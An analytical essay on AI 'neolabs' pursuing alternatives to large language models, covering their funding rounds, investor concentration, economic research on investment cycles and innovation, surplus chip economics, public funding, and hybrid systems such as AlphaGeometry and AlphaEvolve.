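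Silver's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi in 2017 by playing against itself, without any human games. But scientific problems may not have the perfect rules and clear winner that a game has. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*, Silver's agents would use world models to predict the consequences of their actions and keep learning for months or years.

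Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which AlexNet co-author Ilya Sutskever started in 2024, has published almost nothing about its method. Sutskever says the research concerns overlooked aspects of how the brain works, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*. But in August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* suggested that the company's product might be a language model. Globes reported in Hebrew that it would address existing models' limited memory and adapt to each user in real time. Today's models normally keep the same weights after training, so adapting in real time could be a large technical change even if the product is still a language model.

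The AI researcher François Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched Ndea in January 2025 to work on program synthesis. Given a few examples, its software would search for a short program that fits them. If 3 becomes 7 and 5 becomes 11, one such program is "double the number and add 1". A neural network might need thousands of examples to learn the same rule and could still fail on very large numbers.

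The difficulty is the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill described in 1973. With 50 possible operations at each step, there are about 98 quadrillion programs of ten steps. Ndea wants to use neural networks to suggest the most promising operations. If the networks could narrow the choice to three at each step, only 59,049 programs would remain.

Other companies want to replace the chips. Naveen Rao, a former head of AI at the software company Databricks, founded Unconventional AI to make computers that exploit the physical behaviour of their circuits. In an analogue circuit, for instance, a voltage V can represent a number. Passing it through a component with conductance G multiplies the two, and joining the wires adds up the currents:

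I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + G₃V₃ + …

This is the weighted sum that each unit of a neural network needs, and the circuit calculates it with far less switching than a digital chip. But heat and small manufacturing differences make the answer slightly wrong.

The funding figures for AMI Labs below come from Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*, and those for SSI come from Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, which cites The Economist. Ndea did not announce a funding amount at its launch.

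| Laboratory | Latest large round | Backers |
|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion in March 2026, at $3.5 billion before the new money | Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Bezos Expeditions led; Nvidia, Samsung and the French state bank Bpifrance also invested |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion in April 2026, at $5.1 billion | Sequoia and Lightspeed led; Nvidia, Google and Index also invested |
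| SSI | A reported $5 billion in July 2026, with a valuation of about $32 billion | Nvidia; earlier investors include Alphabet, Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia |
| Unconventional AI | $475 million in December 2025, at $4.5 billion | Andreessen Horowitz and Lightspeed led |

SSI has raised $8 billion in total according to The Economist, or $7 billion according to PitchBook data cited in Channel 24's *Nvidia інвестує мільярди в стартап Іллі Суцкевера*.

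### How much neolabs have raised

The venture firm Leonis Capital counted $94.3 billion invested in 119 neolabs since 2024, in a report that Sina republished in Chinese as *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). The Economist counted only 29 neolabs founded over two years, with $23 billion in funding. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* reports more than 40 neolabs and $40 billion in funding over three years.

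These totals differ mainly because nobody agrees on what a neolab is. Leonis Capital's list includes humanoid robot makers and Mistral, a French company that sells language models and has about $400 million in annual revenue. Even the largest total is roughly what Anthropic raised in its share offering.

Leonis Capital also sorted the neolabs by how expensive it is to test their ideas and how soon a success could earn money:

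| Type of research | Neolabs | Share of the money | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive to test, slow to earn | 60 | 60% | World models, general-purpose robots, superintelligence laboratories without products |
| Expensive to test, quick to earn | 24 | 30% | Frontier models, military systems |
| Cheap to test, quick to earn | 26 | 8% | Small models, formal reasoning |
| Cheap to test, slow to earn | 9 | 2% | Safety research, probabilistic methods |

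One of the latest funding rounds went to Discovery Loop, the start-up of former Google chief scientist Jeff Dean. On December 2, 2026, it announced $1.2 billion from a group led by Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures, according to CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion*. Alphabet and more than 200 individuals also invested. The individuals included Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun, according to Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026).

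The December announcement is good evidence that investors kept their promises to Discovery Loop after the autumn market fall, but weak evidence that they would make similar promises to neolabs now. Discovery Loop had already named the same lead investors in August, before the fall, when it was reportedly seeking $1 billion at a valuation of about $10 billion. By September it was discussing another round at $50 billion, according to Mint's *AI Startup Discovery Loop, founded by former Google Chief Scientist Jeff Dean*. The December announcement gave no valuation.

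### Leaving language models or extending them

Discovery Loop extends today's dominant method rather than offering an alternative. Its AI agents propose and run experiments, evaluate the results and try again, starting with machine learning. SSI may also be extending the dominant method.

AMI Labs, Ineffable and Ndea are trying to move away from large language models, but all three still use neural networks. At AMI Labs, LeCun is working on models that predict summaries instead of text. At Ineffable, Silver is working on models that learn from experience instead of human examples. Ndea goes furthest, since its software would store what it learns as programs, but it still needs a neural network to guide the search for those programs. New chips are a separate matter, because a more efficient chip might run ordinary language models and strengthen their position.

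A world model may still use some language. In December 2025, LeCun and several future colleagues published VL-JEPA, which answers questions about images and videos. According to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*, it matched slightly larger conventional models while needing 2.85 times fewer decoding operations, the steps that turn its summaries into words. This saving is useful, but it does not yet show that the approach can replace a frontier model.

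Switching to one of these methods would therefore be a smaller change than the switch from hand-written rules to statistics. Researchers could keep most of their skills and much of their software. This makes it easier to change direction than in earlier periods, but also easier for a frontier laboratory to copy a neolab's success.

### The case for redirection

The first reason to expect a downturn to turn AI toward new methods is that it could make chips cheaper to rent. If struggling neoclouds had to halve their rental prices, a neolab that spent $100 million a year on compute could run twice as many experiments. SSI took Nvidia's money largely to get more compute. It expects to increase its computing power tenfold within a year, according to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026).

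Researchers might also become easier to hire. Frontier laboratories need many of their best people to improve existing products and prepare the next release. In a downturn, a laboratory might lay some of them off, and the others would have less reason to stay if their shares lost value. AT&T's cuts had a similar effect in 2002, when LeCun and Vladimir Vapnik both left.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), posted on the forum LessWrong, that a method closer to how the brain learns could overtake language models with far less compute. If he is right, a small group could make the breakthrough even in a downturn, because it would not need billions of dollars of chips. But cheaper chips would also matter less, because the scarce resource would be people with the right ideas. A downturn would help only if it gave those people more time to work on their ideas.

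The final reason is that too many people work on the same thing. Lu, Bao and colleagues (October 2026) examined 7.2 million computer science papers published between 1990 and 2025 in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*. They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and calculated how unequally attention was spread across these keywords each year. On their scale, 0 means that every keyword gets equal attention, and values near 1 mean that a few get nearly all of it. The figure stayed around 0.26 until 2017, when the transformer was introduced, and then rose to 0.33 within eight years.

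AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40% to over 55% in the same period. Researchers who changed fields moved into AI 54% of the time. Lu and colleagues also treated each noun that appeared regularly in abstracts as an idea, and recorded when it entered and left the literature. New ideas multiplied after each breakthrough and then declined, more steeply after the transformer than after AlexNet. Lu and colleagues argue that a dominant method uses up the variety of ideas its successor would have to come from. On this view, a downturn could help by making the dominant method less attractive.

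The narrowing is well documented, but its link to future breakthroughs is much less certain. Nouns are only a rough proxy for ideas, and "AI" in this study includes world models and reinforcement learning as well as language models. The study also gives little support to the idea that a downturn restores variety. The concentration of keywords hardly changed in the early 1990s, when expert systems were losing customers, possibly because AI was then too small to affect computer science as a whole.

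Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, start from nearly the opposite assumption. In their mathematical model, related technologies help each other grow. Each technology has a ceiling on its growth, and with a single neighbour, the ceiling rises like this:

growth of ceiling = σ × (neighbour's size − own size)

A field's ceiling rises at a rate proportional to how much larger its neighbour is, and does not change if the neighbour is smaller. Suppose language models have size 10 and world models have size 1, a difference of 9. If language models shrink to size 4, the difference falls to 3, and the ceiling for world models rises only a third as fast.

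This is an assumption rather than a finding about world models, but the history of self-driving cars gives it some support, since Wayve and Waymo benefited from advances in a better-funded branch of AI. Language models probably both hurt and help other methods. They compete with those methods for researchers, but the industry around language models pays for chips and software that the other methods also need.

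### Why neolabs might fail first

Only 16 of the 119 neolabs on Leonis Capital's list disclose any revenue. A company with customers can raise prices or cut research, but a neolab without customers has to find another investor before its cash runs out. AMI Labs' chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, has said the company begins with fundamental research and will not have a product in three months or revenue in six.

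Investors also have little evidence to use when valuing such a company. Drug start-ups can raise money after each successful clinical trial, but neolabs have no comparable series of tests. Leonis Capital found that prices depend partly on the founders' reputations and on how eager other investors are. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation in 2025. It sought a $50 billion valuation late that year but did not complete the round, even during a boom.

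Many neolabs also have the same few backers. Lightspeed has invested in Ineffable, SSI and Discovery Loop. Lightspeed and Index were also leading talks to invest up to $700 million in Emulate, according to Dina's *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (2026). PitchBook-NVCA (2026) found that 0.05% of venture deals in 2025 accounted for half of the total deal value. Investors that normally buy both listed and private shares, and often help fund the largest rounds, made fewer deals than in any year since 2020. If a few investors pulled back, it could therefore affect many neolabs at once.

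Nvidia holds shares in 34 of the 119 neolabs, more than any venture firm, and sells chips to many of them. Ineffable uses Nvidia chips in Google's cloud, according to Stanciuc's *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (2026). Nvidia and Google both own part of Ineffable. If language model companies ordered fewer chips, Nvidia would have less money for neolabs just when their other investors were becoming cautious.

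In a downturn, a lab can sell itself to a larger company. World Labs, Fei-Fei Li's world-model company, raised $1 billion in early 2026. On September 28, World Labs (2026) announced that it had agreed to join the chip maker AMD, with the sale due to close by the end of the year. In May, the software company SAP acquired Prior Labs, a German neolab whose models make predictions from tables of data. SAP committed more than €1 billion, according to NEA's *The AI Neolab Wild West*. Both labs' research can continue under these deals, but the buyer decides whether it does.

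Some neolabs could last longer than their lack of revenue suggests. Discovery Loop has $1.2 billion and 43 employees, or about $28 million per employee. AMI Labs planned to have about 50 researchers by September. If it spent $200 million a year, its first round would last five years. A downturn would threaten these labs only if they committed their money to large computing contracts. It would be a more immediate danger to neolabs that had not yet raised their first round.

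### What earlier investment cycles did to new ideas

Economists have studied whether easy money funds better ideas or just more bad ones. In *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (2013), Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf followed more than 12,000 American start-ups that received their first venture funding between 1985 and 2004. They called a market hot if many start-ups were getting their first funding at once.

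Start-ups funded in hot markets were less likely to go public, but those that did were worth more on their first day of trading. They also held more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. Lower investment standards alone would not explain these better results, so Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf concluded that investors took bigger risks on more original companies.

The researchers also tested whether the hot markets came about because inventors had better ideas in those years. They used the money that buyout funds had raised earlier. Buyout funds buy established companies, so their fundraising should have little to do with start-ups' ideas, but it tends to rise with venture fundraising because pension funds often invest in both together. The results still suggested that plentiful money itself led investors to choose more original companies.

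A downturn can make original research harder to fund. Investors usually fund a start-up in stages and stop if early experiments fail. If they fear that nobody will fund the next stage, even a promising experiment may be worthless to them, so they prefer companies that can soon support themselves.

In *How Resilient Is Venture-Backed Innovation?*, Sabrina Howell, Josh Lerner, Nanda and Richard Townsend (2020) compared American patents from venture-backed companies with other American patents in good years and recessions between 1976 and 2017. In recessions, the venture-backed companies' patents received fewer citations, drew on a narrower range of earlier work and had weaker links to basic science. The effect was larger for companies whose investors specialised in early stages. When the pandemic reached the United States in 2020, early-stage deals fell by 38% in two months, while later-stage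 investment changed little.

Tania Babina, Asaf Bernstein and Filippo Mezzanotti (2023) studied a much larger crisis, the Great Depression, in *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation*. The Depression hit some parts of the United States much harder than others, partly because more banks failed there. They compared patents in the harder-hit areas with those elsewhere, before and after the crisis. Independent inventors in the harder-hit areas produced far fewer patents, and the decline lasted for decades. The losses were greatest among young inventors and less valuable patents. Large companies, however, produced more patents, particularly from young and inexperienced inventors.

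These results give reason to doubt that researchers who lose their jobs will pursue their own ideas. In the 1930s, many inventors who might have worked independently seem to have joined large companies. A researcher who leaves a failing start-up today could likewise end up at Google, which would concentrate people as well as money in large companies.

None of the studies tracked changes in method, and AI laboratories often keep discoveries secret instead of patenting them. A downturn in AI alone could differ from a general recession, because investors would still have money for other fields. But cleantech investors moved toward easier businesses after their losses, and AI investors might do the same. Original AI methods that needed years of research would then compete for funding with companies that could sell something within months.

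### How long surplus chips would stay useful

Optical fibre can still find a use after decades of lying idle, but AI chips lose value much faster. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, in five years it will buy about 5.4 times as much as it does now. A neolab with a promising method could use today's surplus chips, but a method that needed another 20 years of research, as neural networks did after 1986, would come too late to benefit from them.

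Wear is a smaller problem. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. About half came from faults in the chips or their memory, which implies that roughly 9% of chips would have a fault each year. Some of those faults need only a restart, so most chips should survive for several years.

Owners would also have good reason to keep their chips running. An H100 and its share of the server and cooling use roughly 1.3 kilowatts, which costs about 10 cents an hour at a typical American industrial price. In October 2026, customers actually paid $2.74 an hour to rent one. That rent could fall by 90% and still cover the electricity, though not the building, the staff and the owner's debts.

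Surplus chips would suit some alternatives better than others. World models also rely on large neural networks, so they fit chips designed for matrix multiplication. Learning from experience may fit even better, because many copies of a program can practise separately. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPUs to play games against itself and only 64 newer ones to train the network on the results. Scattered chips with slow connections are of little use for training a large language model, but they could still generate experience.

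Program synthesis would gain less, because testing millions of short programs means running many different sequences of instructions, which ordinary processors handle better than AI chips do. Companies that make new kinds of chip would probably lose, since they would have to compete with surplus AI chips, as Solyndra had to compete with cheap silicon panels. This competition would matter less to companies such as Ricursive Intelligence (2025), which raised $35 million to design chips with AI. It could sell better designs to existing chip makers, though they would have less money to buy them.

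### Could public money fill the gap?

Governments already own small stakes in companies working on alternatives. Bpifrance invested in AMI Labs, and Britain's Sovereign AI fund invested in Ineffable. According to Rothschild & Co, the British fund is also giving six other start-ups access to a public network of supercomputers and discussing access with 30 more. In return, it gets the first chance to invest in several of them.

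Public funding is useful, but it could not replace private money on the present scale. The US National Science Foundation spends about $9 billion a year on all fields of science, while neolabs have been raising more than $30 billion a year on average, according to Leonis Capital. A government would have to choose between keeping one or two large laboratories open and supporting many small projects.

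Small government grants can help companies attract private investment. In *Financing Innovation* (2017), Howell compared companies that narrowly won US Energy Department research grants with companies that narrowly missed them. A first grant of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. The grants seemed to help mostly by paying for prototypes. A second grant of about $1 million had little effect.

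These were mostly small energy companies, and a working prototype helps a company less when investors aren't investing. Still, the result fits the history of neural networks, a field that survived on small grants from CIFAR and on university salaries. Public money seems most valuable for research that is cheap to test but slow to make money, which received only 2% of the neolabs' funding. Researchers could then use a supercomputer to test the best ideas at a larger scale.

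Roman and Bertolotti recommend counter-cyclical funding, or spending more when private investors withdraw. The history of AI gives little reason to expect this. Britain and the United States often cut funding for AI research when it became unpopular, and a recession would also reduce tax revenue. Governments would be more likely to provide the money on time if they committed it before the downturn, in grants lasting five years or more.

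### Language models inside other systems

Even if another method succeeds, it may still use a language model for part of the work. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) solves geometry problems by combining a symbolic program with a language model. The symbolic program derives everything that follows from the known facts. If that doesn't solve the problem, the language model suggests an extra point or line, and the symbolic program tries again. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with ten for the best earlier program.

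AlphaProof, also from DeepMind, used a language model differently, to translate mathematical problems from ordinary language into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Another network then learned to find proofs by trial and error, much as AlphaZero learned chess. In 2024, AlphaProof and a newer version of AlphaGeometry solved four of that year's six Olympiad problems, enough for a silver medal.

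But one component can also take over the work of the others. A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google solved five of the six problems in ordinary English, without Lean or a separate symbolic program. The models searched for proofs in their own reasoning instead. Researchers who expect language models to become a minor part of larger systems have to allow for this possibility.

A more stable combination pairs a language model with an automatic test to search for better algorithms. In DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), language models suggest changes to a computer program, the test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for more changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method known before. The language model did not have to be right often, because the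 test rejected its mistakes, but the method works only where somebody can write such a test.

Robot makers use language models for their general knowledge, but the models are too slow to control every movement. Figure, an American company, divided the work between two networks in its Helix system (2025). A model with 7 billion weights interprets the scene and the instruction, updating its output seven to nine times a second. A network with 80 million weights uses that output to adjust the robot's movements 200 times a second. LeCun's world models could eventually replace the larger model, or could predict the results of its suggestions before the robot acts.

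Companies developing alternatives to language models may find those models most useful for programming. CNA reports that Discovery Loop's agents have completed more than 5,000 rounds of improvement to its models and infrastructure. According to Infobae, the company also claims that its employees are at least ten times as productive as those elsewhere, but it has published no supporting data. A much smaller gain would still help a neolab that could not afford more engineers.

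Language models could therefore speed up work on a method that replaces them. Some would remain available in a downturn even if their makers failed, because their weights are public. A small laboratory could use one to write its simulations, test its code and search for mistakes, but the laboratory would still have to decide which experiments were worth running.
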